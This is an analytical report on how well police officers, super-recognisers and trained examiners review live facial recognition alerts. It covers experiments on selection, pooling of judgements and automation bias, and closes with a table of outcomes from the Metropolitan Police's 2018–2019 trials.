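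Feedback is more promising in principle. White and colleagues say that telling people whether each answer was right brings real but modest gains. All eleven courses gave trainees some feedback, so a little feedback during a short course is evidently not enough. Feedback can also make people worse at spotting fakes. In an earlier experiment that Weatherford and colleagues describe, people who learned the result of each decision accepted even more of the rare fake IDs.

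Live facial recognition (LFR) operators find out whether an alert was correct only if officers stop the person and check. Nearly all of the alerts that operators accept turn out to be correct, so an operator might naturally conclude that they should accept more.

Differences between individuals are much larger than the gains from these courses. Scores among the passport staff and examiners in the 2015 study ran from 20 to 85 per cent, so a force might gain more by choosing its reviewers carefully than by training them. It would need to score candidates separately on same-person and different-person pairs, because someone who says "same" to almost everything could do well on a single overall score. *Understanding face matching* reports that people who are good at recognising same-person pairs are not usually better at spotting different-person pairs, and are sometimes slightly worse. In Sydney,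 officers' Glasgow scores predicted how well they caught wrong photographs at the desks but not how well they accepted right ones.

### From the test to the street

All of these experiments test only how people judge images. Participants must answer even when unsure, whereas an LFR operator can ask a colleague to look and an engagement officer can ask the person's name. Laboratory error rates therefore overstate the chance that a wrong match ends in an arrest. They also cannot be used on their own to estimate how often officers stop the wrong person, because that depends on more than reviewers' errors.

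The participants also faced no consequences for wrong answers. Police may take more care, but the passport officers took longer than students over each pair and were hardly more accurate. The consequences of a mistake could have more effect on whether a reviewer tends to accept or reject doubtful matches. Fear of letting a violent man walk past may lead a reviewer to accept them, while fear of humiliating a stranger may lead a reviewer to reject them. The experiments cannot show which fear would have more influence, because the students had neither.

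White and colleagues suggest testing staff during their real work by adding known matches to the lists they check. A police force could similarly add pairs of look-alikes to an operator's queue of alerts, without telling her which they were, and count how many she accepted during a real deployment. It would also have to make sure that no officer acted on a planted alert.

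## Experiments on super-recognisers and trained examiners

A police force that wants better reviewers than the average officer could look for super-recognisers or forensic facial examiners. Super-recognisers score far above average on tests of face memory or face matching without special training. Forensic facial examiners compare images of faces for investigators and courts, usually feature by feature, and owe their skill to training and practice. Psychologists have tested both groups against students, police officers and software. The more closely a test resembles the operator's job in a control van, the more its results apply there.

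### Finding super-recognisers

Psychologists came across the first super-recognisers by accident, while developing tests for people who have trouble recognising faces. One of those tests, the Cambridge Face Memory Test, is still the most widely used. People taking it study six faces, then try to pick them out from groups of three as the photographs get harder. The Glasgow test doesn't require people to remember faces.

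Researchers then set a cut-off, often two standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and if scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above the cut-off. The short Glasgow test is too easy for this cut-off. Its average is 81.3 per cent and its standard deviation is about 9.7 points, so the cut-off would be 100.7 per cent, which is higher than a perfect score.

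Researchers also disagree on which tests to use. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, note that some studies rely on the memory test alone, while others require high scores on several tests. One much-cited study from 2018 accepted anyone who was above average on any test in the literature. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, trace the disagreement to the different aims of neuropsychologists, who want to understand the full range of human ability, and forensic researchers, who want to know whom the police should employ.

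Memory tests and matching tests pick out partly different people because someone who can see small differences between faces but has an ordinary memory can do well at matching. Ramon and Vowels describe a study of six people who had qualified through the memory test, three of whom were superior only at remembering faces. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues gave both tests to 114 students and found a correlation of 0.385, so rank on one test accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in rank on the other.

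Researchers still dispute whether face perception and face memory are separate abilities. Lander and colleagues describe a study in which 151 people did 14 tasks and the results separated the two, but also a later proposal that a single general ability explains both. In 2025, *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures* reported that 32 super-recognisers were better on average than 32 matched controls at perceiving, matching and remembering faces. Because these are group averages, some of the super-recognisers may excel at only one of the three.

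The police in New South Wales provide the best record of how selection works in practice. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, invited about 17,000 of the force's staff to take three online tests, and about 1,600 completed them. Fifteen people qualified under a strict rule, which required a score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on every test. On the Glasgow test, that meant getting all 40 pairs right. Fifty-four people qualified under a looser rule, which required only the average of the three scores to be that high.

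Thirty-eight of the 54 came to the laboratory for further tests, and many did not repeat their earlier success. By the same cut-off, ten qualified on both memory and matching, 14 on matching only, two on memory only and 12 on neither. Some drop is normal when people are chosen for high scores, because some were lucky the first time. Overall, 36 of the 38 still scored above the comparison group's average, and everyone chosen by the strict rule who took part scored well above it.

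The choice of rule greatly affected how much individuals' scores varied. On one of the follow-up tests, which used lists of look-alikes that software had picked from passport photographs, the strict group averaged 73.4 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The larger group averaged 65.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points, so some of its members must have done little better than ordinary students, who average about 46 per cent.

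Ramon and Vowels used harder and more realistic material. The Berlin police invited all of their nearly 18,000 officers to take three laboratory tests and then five tests built from real police images. The wrong answers in those five were faces that a recognition program had mistaken for the target, the kind of error an LFR operator has to spot. Only 270 officers completed all eight tests, and 68 of them qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests.

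These 68 did better as a group on all five police tests, with the largest advantage on the hardest. But some officers who had not qualified did extremely well. A statistical model trained to tell from the police tests who had qualified was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A laboratory test therefore identifies some capable people but misses others. Ramon helped to design the Berlin police tests and advises the force, so she has an interest in showing that laboratory tests are not enough. She and Vowels have published the officers' scores, so other researchers can check them.

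### The Metropolitan Police's team

By 2015 the Met had a team of super-recognisers at New Scotland Yard who identified suspects from security footage and in person. The force recruited them from its own ranks, using their interest in faces and a memory test it has not disclosed. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four of them in their office on a normal working day. The four averaged 95.8 per cent on the Glasgow test, compared with 81.3 per cent for the norm group of police trainees. They scored 90.3 per cent on a harder test, which used photographs of male models whose hair, clothes and lighting changed from one picture to the next, while students scored 73.6 per cent.

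On the Glasgow test, the four made fewer than a quarter as many mistakes as the trainees. Their lead on both tests was about one and a half standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly one person in 16 would match or beat the four's average score. A large force probably has many such people it hasn't identified.

Robertson and colleagues also tested people on very poor images, only 30 pixels wide, of celebrities and their professional lookalikes. The four officers correctly judged 93 per cent of the faces they knew well, and students 73 per cent. With less familiar celebrities, the officers scored 80 per cent and the students 67 per cent. This suggests that the officers remain skilled even when images are poor, though few people on a watchlist are as familiar as even a minor celebrity.

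The sample was only four officers, and they differed from the students in more than natural ability. They had volunteered for the work, practised it daily and perhaps cared more about the result. Balsdon and colleagues investigated how much of such an advantage comes from selection alone. They had students review lists of four faces that Australian passport software had picked as similar to an applicant. Half of the lists included an old photograph of the applicant. A week earlier, the same students had taken the Cambridge and Glasgow tests and a different version of the list task.

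The students whose earlier scores were at least one standard deviation above the average did about 7 percentage points better than the whole group, a gain the researchers called "surprisingly modest". But when the list did not contain the applicant, the selected students wrongly reported a match over a third less often than the whole group (13.1 per cent of lists, against 20.8 per cent). When the list did contain the applicant, they reported a match on 78.1 per cent of lists, against 74.5 per cent.

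If reviewers with these rates received 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones, the unselected group would cause about 17 wrong stops and the selected group about 10. Selection would raise the share of correct stops from 47 to 60 per cent. The rates come from lists of four faces, so they show how much selection can help but not what an LFR operator would achieve.

Students' scores on the same task a week earlier, with different faces, best predicted how well they did (a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the memory test and 0.46 for the Glasgow test). A force choosing LFR operators would therefore probably do best to test candidates on real or realistic alerts.

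### Examiners, super-recognisers and software

In 2018 Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a comparison of examiners, super-recognisers, untrained people and algorithms. Towler and colleagues report that the examiners, super-recognisers and neural networks were all highly accurate, at 83 to 96 per cent. The study accepted super-recognisers who were merely above average on some test, so it may have understated how accurate a strictly selected group can be.

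Towler and colleagues' larger comparison of people and neural networks used the 2018 edition of a test that European forensic institutes set for their own staff. The test had 20 difficult pairs of faces. Sixty-five of the 106 untrained participants were Met officers with no experience of comparing faces. The accuracy measure can be read as the chance that a judge rates a same-person pair as more alike than a different-person pair, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

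| Group | Number tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Neural networks | 10 | 87.6% |
| Untrained people | 106 | 76.2% |

The differences between examiners, super-recognisers and networks could be due to chance. But the examiners took 8.7 hours on average over the 20 pairs, or 26 minutes a pair, and the super-recognisers took about three minutes a pair, which is still more time than anyone reviewing a live alert has.

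In another test by Towler and colleagues, examiners did no better than students when people saw each pair for two seconds, while super-recognisers clearly beat both groups. With 30 seconds, the examiners did better than the students. Dunn and colleagues found the same in New South Wales, where the officers beat the examiners at two seconds and equalled them at 30. An LFR review usually lasts between two and 30 seconds, which is probably too short for examiners to use most of their skill.

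Super-recognisers leaned strongly towards answering "same person", a weakness that the accuracy figures do not show because they take no account of where a judge draws the line between "same" and "different". Nearly a third of super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, an error the examiners never made. The examiners answered "inconclusive" on 9.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for the super-recognisers. Police super-recognisers leaned further towards "same" than those from the general public, so working for a police force had evidently not made them more cautious.

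Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more often. But in both groups, the more confident people tended to be more accurate.

An LFR operator's tendency to answer "same" does little harm when nearly every alert is correct, but when most are false it leads officers to approach the wrong people. Towler and colleagues recommend super-recognisers for border control, surveillance and reviewing the results of automated searches, on the grounds that further investigation can quickly expose a wrong match. In LFR, though, further investigation generally means stopping the person.

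The comparisons with software are more out of date than those between people. Ramon and Vowels point out that many studies of people and machines relied on methods that are now obsolete, and that the test with the two-second limit dates from before neural networks dominated the field. Current commercial programs would probably beat the open-source networks in the table, and their mistakes may differ from those of the older programs that supplied the look-alikes in several of these experiments. According to Ramon and Vowels, little research has examined how super-recognisers perform when they work with software.

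### Pooling judgments

The forensic laboratories were more accurate than single examiners, which suggests that several judges are better than one. The laboratories' teams had about three members on average, but Towler and colleagues could not see how the teams had reached their answers. The researchers therefore simulated teams by averaging the ratings of two or three experts who had never conferred. These averages were about as accurate as the laboratories' answers.

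Averaging ratings also helps ordinary people. Balsdon and colleagues asked students to rate each pair on a five-point scale from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match". On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, individual students scored 0.873 on average, and the averaged ratings of three students scored 0.941. With three students from the selected group, the score was 0.963. By this measure, adding two more people raised accuracy more than choosing a better person did, and doing both raised it further. Averaging the ratings of more than eight people added almost nothing.

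Averaging several people's judgements helps partly because, as with a second reviewer, they make different mistakes. It also moderates people who are too ready to say "match" or "no match". Balsdon and colleagues found that some teams of three did consistently better than their members' individual scores would predict, but this consistency disappeared when they used a measure unaffected by a leaning towards either answer.

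Towler and colleagues found that combining a person with a neural network worked better than combining two people in almost every case they tried, and the best combinations scored up to 99 per cent. Combining two networks gained less, which the researchers attribute to the networks' similar designs and training photographs. Combining judgements can also fail when one source is much worse than the other, as Phillips and colleagues found with people and a neural network.

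These gains come from averaging ratings that people gave separately, but police forces do not usually combine opinions this way. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, studied how people judge faces when they already know someone else's answer. They showed 195 people short CCTV-style clips, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether both showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, participants read that a super-recogniser had judged the pair a match or a non-match. These statements were wrong half of the time.

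When the photograph showed the man in the clip, participants were right about 82 per cent of the time with no statement, and 76 per cent after reading that a super-recogniser had rejected the match. When it showed someone else, accuracy was 79 per cent with no statement and 76 per cent after a false report of a match, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who scored well on the Cambridge memory test were swayed as much as the others. Only one of the 195 scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the experiment does not show whether super-recognisers would resist. It also tested memory, because the clip was no longer visible when the photograph appeared.

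An engagement officer who hears "the super-recogniser says it's him" before looking at the images is poorly placed to correct a mistake. A force could get more from a second opinion by having two or three people rate the same alert at once, on separate screens, before they hear each other's views. The rating takes no longer than a single review but needs more staff.

### Objections and replies

David White, who leads a face research laboratory at the University of New South Wales and worked on several of these studies, has urged police and security agencies not to defer to super-recognisers. He says in Cosmos' *People with an ability we don’t understand* that it is critical to know the limits of their ability and how likely they are to make errors. The experiments measured error rates on particular sets of photographs, from 4 per cent on the Glasgow test to about a quarter on the passport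 lists, but nobody has published an error rate for live alerts.

The UK's Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for forensic evidence in criminal proceedings. Gillian Tully, a former regulator, said that as far as she knew, no organisation that interpreted CCTV images had met them, according to The Justice Gap's *Former regulator warns of miscarriages of justice*. She was criticising CCTV interpretation in general, not super-recognisers in particular. The Regulator's code now requires a declaration of whether the work complies. According to evidence to the UK Parliament, this depends on whether the method is validated, the person has demonstrated competence and there are documented procedures. Lawyers can challenge evidence that does not comply.

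These questions are hard to answer for super-recognisers. An examiner can list the features she compared, but a super-recogniser who decides in two seconds has little procedure to document. A force could instead validate each super-recogniser by regularly measuring their errors on realistic material. The legal concern is weaker for LFR than for court evidence, because officers normally confirm the person's identity by other means before arresting them.

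Weak selection is the more damaging objection. According to Curley and colleagues, Bate found that only three of 30 police officers who had passed screening as super-recognisers were consistently superior on three difficult matching tests. Emma Portch, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, adds that people volunteer because they believe they are good with faces, and are often wrong. But Balsdon and colleagues found that students' answers to a questionnaire about their own ability predicted their performance on the passport lists about as well as the memory test did, though neither predicted it strongly.

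Strict rules and repeated testing answer much of this objection, but they require testing many people to find a few. A commercial certificate would also need to be based on strict rules and repeated testing. Ramon and Vowels note that even researchers have sometimes used screening tests with no published procedure or norms, and a police force could learn very little from a certificate based on such a test.

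No force appears to have announced that it selects LFR operators by a test of face matching. In the London trials, super-recognisers worked on the street, not at the review screen. Spotting a wanted person in a crowd depends largely on memory. In New South Wales, super-recognisers recognised more faces than students did, but were no better at remembering where they had seen them. Reviewing alerts requires matching faces, and 14 of the 38 officers in New South Wales qualified on matching but not on memory, so a force that tested only memory would have passed over people well suited to the task.

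## Experiments on whether people defer to the machine's answer

In most face-matching tests, people compare two photographs without knowing what anyone else has concluded about them. An LFR operator sees a pair of faces only after the software has flagged it as a possible match. If knowing this sways her, she is a weaker check on the software than her score on a matching test suggests.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, or despite what one's own check shows. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. An operator who approves an alert after barely glancing at the watchlist photograph shows the weak form. If she notices that the two men's ears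 are different shapes but approves the alert because the software is usually right, she shows the strong form. The opposite error, which researchers call disuse, is rejecting good advice out of distrust or overconfidence. In live facial recognition, disuse leads to false rejections.

### Telling deference from good sense

Agreeing with a machine is often sensible, for example when the software is right 97 times in 100 and a person working alone is right 75 times. To test whether people also follow the machine when it is wrong, researchers show different people the same pair of faces, with a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer beside it, and compare their responses.

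People can become less accurate on the planted errors even when they use the machine sensibly. If someone cannot decide about a difficult pair of faces, it makes sense to follow an aid that is nearly always right, although it will occasionally mislead them. It is more worrying if people accept wrong answers about pairs they would have judged correctly alone.

A planted answer could do harm by drawing attention away from the faces, which would make people worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. It could also leave that ability alone and change how much likeness people require before they say "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing uncertain judgements, measures the two effects separately. With h and k again standing for the shares of true and false pairs that someone accepts,

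sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(k)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(h) + z(k))

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of 0. A lower c means that the person accepts pairs on less likeness.

### Labels beside the faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) wrote *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* with supervisors of airport passport gates in mind. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Only 15 of the 210 pairs showed different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent read "unresolved".

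The researchers told the first group that some labels were wrong and that they should ignore all the labels. The students were still 9 percentage points less accurate on same-person pairs with a wrong label than with a right one, and 8 points less accurate on different-person pairs. The researchers gave the second group instructions closer to an operator's, telling them that most labels were right and that they should check each pair carefully. The gaps in this group were larger, at about 19 points on same-person pairs and 22 on different-person pairs. When two different people carried the label "same", the students recognised that they were different 48 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when the label was "unresolved".

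In the third experiment, the researchers tried to build up trust. During the first 70 pairs they told the students after each answer whether it was right, and they planted no wrong labels until the last 70. In those last 70, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. The 39-point gap is uncertain because each student saw only one different-person pair wrongly labelled "same", which makes 30 answers in all. The students could also have learned by then that nearly every pair matched. On different-person pairs labelled "unresolved", their accuracy was as low as 40 per cent, so some of their mistakes reflect a general readiness to say "same". An LFR operator who sees one correct alert after another would learn both to trust the software and to expect a match.

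*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* tested whether labels distract people or shift their criterion for judging that two faces match. The researchers analysed answers from 343 volunteers, who rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and were told that the labels came from either a computer or another human. The labels were right half the time.

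Volunteers accepted as matches 25 per cent of the different-person pairs labelled "same" and 17 per cent of those labelled "different". Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. It was 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 with none, and the margins of error overlapped. The criterion moved from 0.27 with "different" labels to 0.05 with "same" labels, and those margins did not overlap. People could evidently still see the differences between the faces, but needed less likeness to call them a match when the label said "same". This contradicts Fysh and Bindemann's suggestion that students attended to the labels instead of the faces, although people have little reason to do that when the labels are right half the time.

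Labels changed volunteers' answers by the same amount whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). What psychologists call automation bias in face matching may therefore be largely a response to any earlier answer. A second immigration officer who hears that a police officer has accepted a match may be as susceptible to this bias as an operator looking at an alert.

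*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the algorithm's answer moved people's ratings more when the faces were masked. A reviewer is therefore likely to rely more on the software when she can see less of the face.

The table shows the share of pairs that people accepted as the same person, with and without a "same" label. It omits pairs labelled "different" because LFR operators never see them. For Fysh and Bindemann's students, "no answer" means the pair was labelled "unresolved".

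| Experiment | Same person, no answer | Same person, labelled "same" | Different people, no answer | Different people, labelled "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 76% | 81% | 37% | 39% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check carefully | 74% | 85% | 31% | 52% |
| *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* | 70% | 72% | 19% | 25% |

In every row, the "same" label raised both kinds of acceptance. The rise was largest when students were told to check carefully, probably because that instruction led them to start from the label.

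### Accurate aids

A reviewer might reasonably pay little attention to labels that are wrong one time in five. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) used a much more accurate system and told participants how accurate it was. They took 168 difficult face pairs that a real neural network had classified correctly, then introduced errors on the pairs closest to the network's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to go wrong. Participants judged 84 pairs alone. For the other 84, some saw "Computer says" followed by "same" or "different", while a control group saw that the computer was offline.

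In the first experiment the simulated aid was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, or 97.6 per cent. The 53 people who used it improved from 75.5 to 83.5 per cent correct, while the control group stayed at about 75. People who used the aid would have done far better if they had copied its answer every time.

A score of 83.5 per cent means about 14 mistakes on 84 pairs. The aid's two wrong answers can explain at most two of them, so the average participant overruled at least 12 correct answers. Rejecting the aid's correct answers therefore lowered accuracy much more than deferring to its wrong ones did.

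These participants also deferred to the aid. When it wrongly answered "same" about two different people, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 points compared with unaided viewing, against 3 points in the control group. Only two pairs were involved, however. The errors that people left uncorrected on easy pairs, mentioned earlier, are better evidence of automation bias than any error on a difficult pair, because participants could have seen the right answer themselves.

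People using an accurate aid scored lower than the aid did alone in all five of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, including one in which the researchers did not tell them how accurate it was. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports the same shortfall when only a tenth of the pairs were mismatches, and no participant scored as well as the system.

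Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 people an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time to see who would benefit most. On average, people were again less accurate than it was, but those who trusted automation more benefited more from using the aid. A few scored 100 per cent, so they followed every correct answer and caught every wrong one.

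These few cases show that a person can improve on the results of a very accurate system. That isn't enough reason for a police force to look for operators who trust the software. Trusting participants did better mainly because so many of the software's answers were correct, and a person can improve a lot by accepting correct answers while still missing most of the errors.

### Police officers and other professionals

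The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public. The Dutch researchers Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 serving police officers in *'Just like I thought'*, although the task was not face matching. Each officer read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would choose by instinct. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, officers expect the robbers to head for the motorway in a fast car. The system recommended the instinctive place to some officers and the other to the rest.

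When the system gave no explanation, officers rated their trust in its recommendation at 5.26 out of 7 if it matched their instinct and 4.73 if it did not. Explanations made no reliable difference. Officers who trusted the recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are more prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what one already believes) than to automation bias.

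A gap of half a point on a trust scale is modest evidence for that conclusion. The researchers' analysis excluded a group that received no recommendation, so the results do not show how many officers chose a different place because of the system. Because neither place was wrong, the experiment also could not show whether officers would follow a bad answer.

The finding fits part of an engagement officer's work. If she already thinks a man is avoiding her eye, an alert on him may look like confirmation. It fits the comparison of faces less well. Officers know from experience how robbers escape, but they usually have no opinion about whether a stranger is the man in a photograph until they see the alert, and the alert influences the one they form.

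Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no sign of automation bias among 1,345 civil servants. These officials were also no more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype, although the researchers had found that pattern among citizens. The study took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and the researchers think the publicity had made officials more alert. Publicity about wrongful stops could have a similar effect on LFR operators, at least for a while.

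Evidence from fingerprint examiners, whose work is closer to comparing faces, is less reassuring. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues ran real searches of a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, where the software normally puts the most similar one, and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one. They were trained specialists working without a time limit, so neither training nor time fully protects against this bias.

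### When every answer is "match"

The experiments mix "same" and "different" labels, whereas every LFR alert amounts to a "same" label, so disuse by an operator can only mean dismissing correct alerts. Because every alert carries the same label, operators are probably also less likely to notice the software's influence on them.

The harm from deference depends on the share of alerts that are correct. If the reviewers performed like Fysh and Bindemann's second group, 20 correct and 80 false alerts would lead to about 40 stops with unlabelled pairs, 37 per cent of them of the right person. Labelling every pair "same" would raise this to about 59 stops, 29 per cent of them of the right person. If 990 of 1,000 alerts were correct, the "same" label would lead the same reviewers to accept alerts for about 109 more sought people and only two more strangers.

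A force whose alerts are nearly all correct could therefore decide that some deference does more good than harm. But the review exists to protect people who are wrongly flagged, and deference would cut the chance that the reviewer clears them from 69 to 48 per cent.

An operator may also learn why the person is on the watchlist, which the labels in these experiments did not include. The 2025 study of simulated searches tested the effect of such details on 148 American adults, who saw a surveillance image of a robber and three look-alikes, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly described one look-alike as recently paroled after similar crimes, one as in prison at the time of the robbery and one as a former coastguard. Participants rated the supposed parolee as looking most like the robber and most often picked him as the culprit.

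An engagement officer who reads "wanted for rape" beside a face may likewise see more resemblance than there is. She needs that information to judge the risk of approaching the person, but she could compare the faces first. Putting the reason for the listing on the next screen would take no extra time.

### Ways to reduce deference

Telling people to ignore the machine's answer is the easiest remedy, but it works only in part. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, students told to ignore the labels made fewer errors on wrongly labelled pairs than students told to check them, though the difference could have been chance. The labels still affected the answers of the students told to ignore them.

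Hiding the similarity score has produced mixed results. In a separate task in the 2025 study, scores changed how alike faces seemed to participants. The 149 participants compared a robber's face with three look-alikes, to which the researchers had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average resemblance rating was 4.21 for the face with the highest score, 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest.

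Real similarity scores carry information, whereas random ones are bound to mislead. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, participants who saw a similarity score beside the aid's answer were 86.6 per cent accurate, 3 points higher than those who saw the answer alone, though a difference of that size could be chance. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people were equally accurate with a score and with only a yes or no, but the yes or no made them more likely to answer "match". A reviewer who sees a score just above the threshold can tell that the software only narrowly raised the alert.

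Naser and colleagues reproduced the Italian police's search screen and showed people lists of 50 faces with no similarity percentages, with percentages, or with percentages they were told to disregard. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the three groups. When faces appeared one at a time and the right person was missing from the list, people wrongly picked someone on 24 per cent of lists without percentages, 44 per cent with them and 52 per cent when told to disregard them. With only 20 people in each group, this pattern was not statistically significant. In the same layout, people told to disregard the percentages also called up the original face for comparison far more often, but were no more accurate.

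In LFR, hiding the score would do little to reduce the software's influence on the reviewer, who would still know that it had raised an alert. Some fingerprint examiners recommend removing scores and shuffling the list of candidates, but an LFR alert has no such list.

A further step is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* suggests that examiners could decide independently and a third party could then combine their answers with the algorithm's, much as researchers did when they averaged separate ratings. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people gave an initial decision and then a final one, but still performed worse than the system alone. Making an initial decision evidently does not ensure that people then give the machine's answer the right weight.

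An LFR operator cannot judge a pair of faces before learning the software's answer, because she knows from seeing the pair on her screen that the software matched it. Planting look-alike pairs in her queue would measure her errors and could also restore some doubt about whether each pair is a true match. If she knew that some pairs were planted, a pair's appearance in the queue would no longer be a good reason to accept it.

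Fysh and Bindemann's experiments offer indirect support. Students who saw wrong labels from the start made fewer errors on wrongly labelled pairs than those who saw none until the final part of the experiment. But the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable, and only the third group was told whether its answers were right, so seeing wrong labels early may not have caused the difference.

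Carragher and colleagues note that mistakes obvious to a human can make people distrust a system's other answers, so planting obvious mismatches could lead operators to dismiss more correct alerts. Pairs that score just above the threshold, like those Carragher and Hancock used, would resemble the software's real errors. There would also have to be enough planted pairs, because people often miss rare mismatches. On a day with 25 alerts, five planted pairs would make up a sixth of the queue.

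None of these experiments required participants to write down reasons for accepting or rejecting a match. The closest they came was asking volunteers to rate their certainty on a seven-point scale, and the labels still moved the ratings by up to a full step, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". Naming the features that agree and differ would require a closer look, but a reviewer has little time and may write the reason afterwards to suit a decision already made. Much would depend on which decisions need a reason. If an operator has to justify rejecting an alert but can accept one with a click, she has another incentive to agree with the software.

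## What observers saw when officers handled alerts in London and South Wales

Two teams of academics have watched police officers judge real alerts while the flagged person walked away, which no reviewer in these experiments had to do. One team followed the Met's trials in London in 2018 and 2019, and the other followed South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018.

The Met ran ten trials of LFR between 2016 and 2019 and invited two academics from the University of Essex to study the last six. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes what happened to each alert. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, watched all six trials from beginning to end, mostly from the control room, where he sat with the officers who reviewed the alerts. He also talked to the teams in the street and attended the briefings and debriefings. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer,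 led the legal analysis. A British research council paid for the work, and the Met did not refuse any of the researchers' requests to speak to its staff.

Officers knew that Fussey was there, and regulators and politicians visited the control room during most of the trials. If being watched affected the officers, it probably made them more careful than usual.

The trials took place on two days at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, two in Soho in the week before Christmas, and two in Romford, on the eastern edge of London. The watchlists held between 306 and 2,401 faces, and the threshold was 0.55 throughout. Officers in the control room had to decide "on the balance of probability" whether each match was correct. If they thought it was, they radioed a description to a team in the street. The team found the person, explained that the system had raised an alert, and asked for a name.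 They then checked the person's identity, usually from a document and otherwise with a mobile fingerprint scanner.

### The 42 alerts

The system raised 46 alerts over the six days. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier alert on the same person. The table shows what happened after the other 42.

| Trial | Alerts | Rejected | Accepted | Lost in the crowd | Stopped | Right person | Wrong person |
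|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 22 | 8 | 14 |

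Officers tried to stop 26 people, lost four of them and checked the identity of the other 22, of whom 14 (64 per cent) were not the person on the watchlist. The much-quoted claim that the system was wrong 81 per cent of the time comes from comparing the eight correct matches with all 42 alerts, which counts everyone officers did not check as a false match.

Even some of the eight correct matches were of little use to the police. The courts had already dealt with the case of one person flagged at Romford, and the cameras flagged the same person again an hour later. Another, in Soho, said the courts had dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and officers arrested them for a lesser one. But one of the 14 people wrongly matched turned out to be wanted for something else, and was among the eight people officers arrested after alerts.

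The counts give a rough measure of how much the human check achieved. If none of the people whose alerts officers rejected, or whom they lost in the crowd, were on the watchlist, officers accepted all eight correct alerts and 18 of the 34 false ones (53 per cent), a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The ratio would be about 2.1 if the four lost people had been on the watchlist, and lower if any of the rejected alerts were correct. The passport officers in Sydney, who had recent photographs and a live person in front of them, had a ratio of 6.7. The London officers had little time and images from a street camera, and they were worse at separating true matches from false ones than all the reviewers in the earlier calculations except those who accepted everything.

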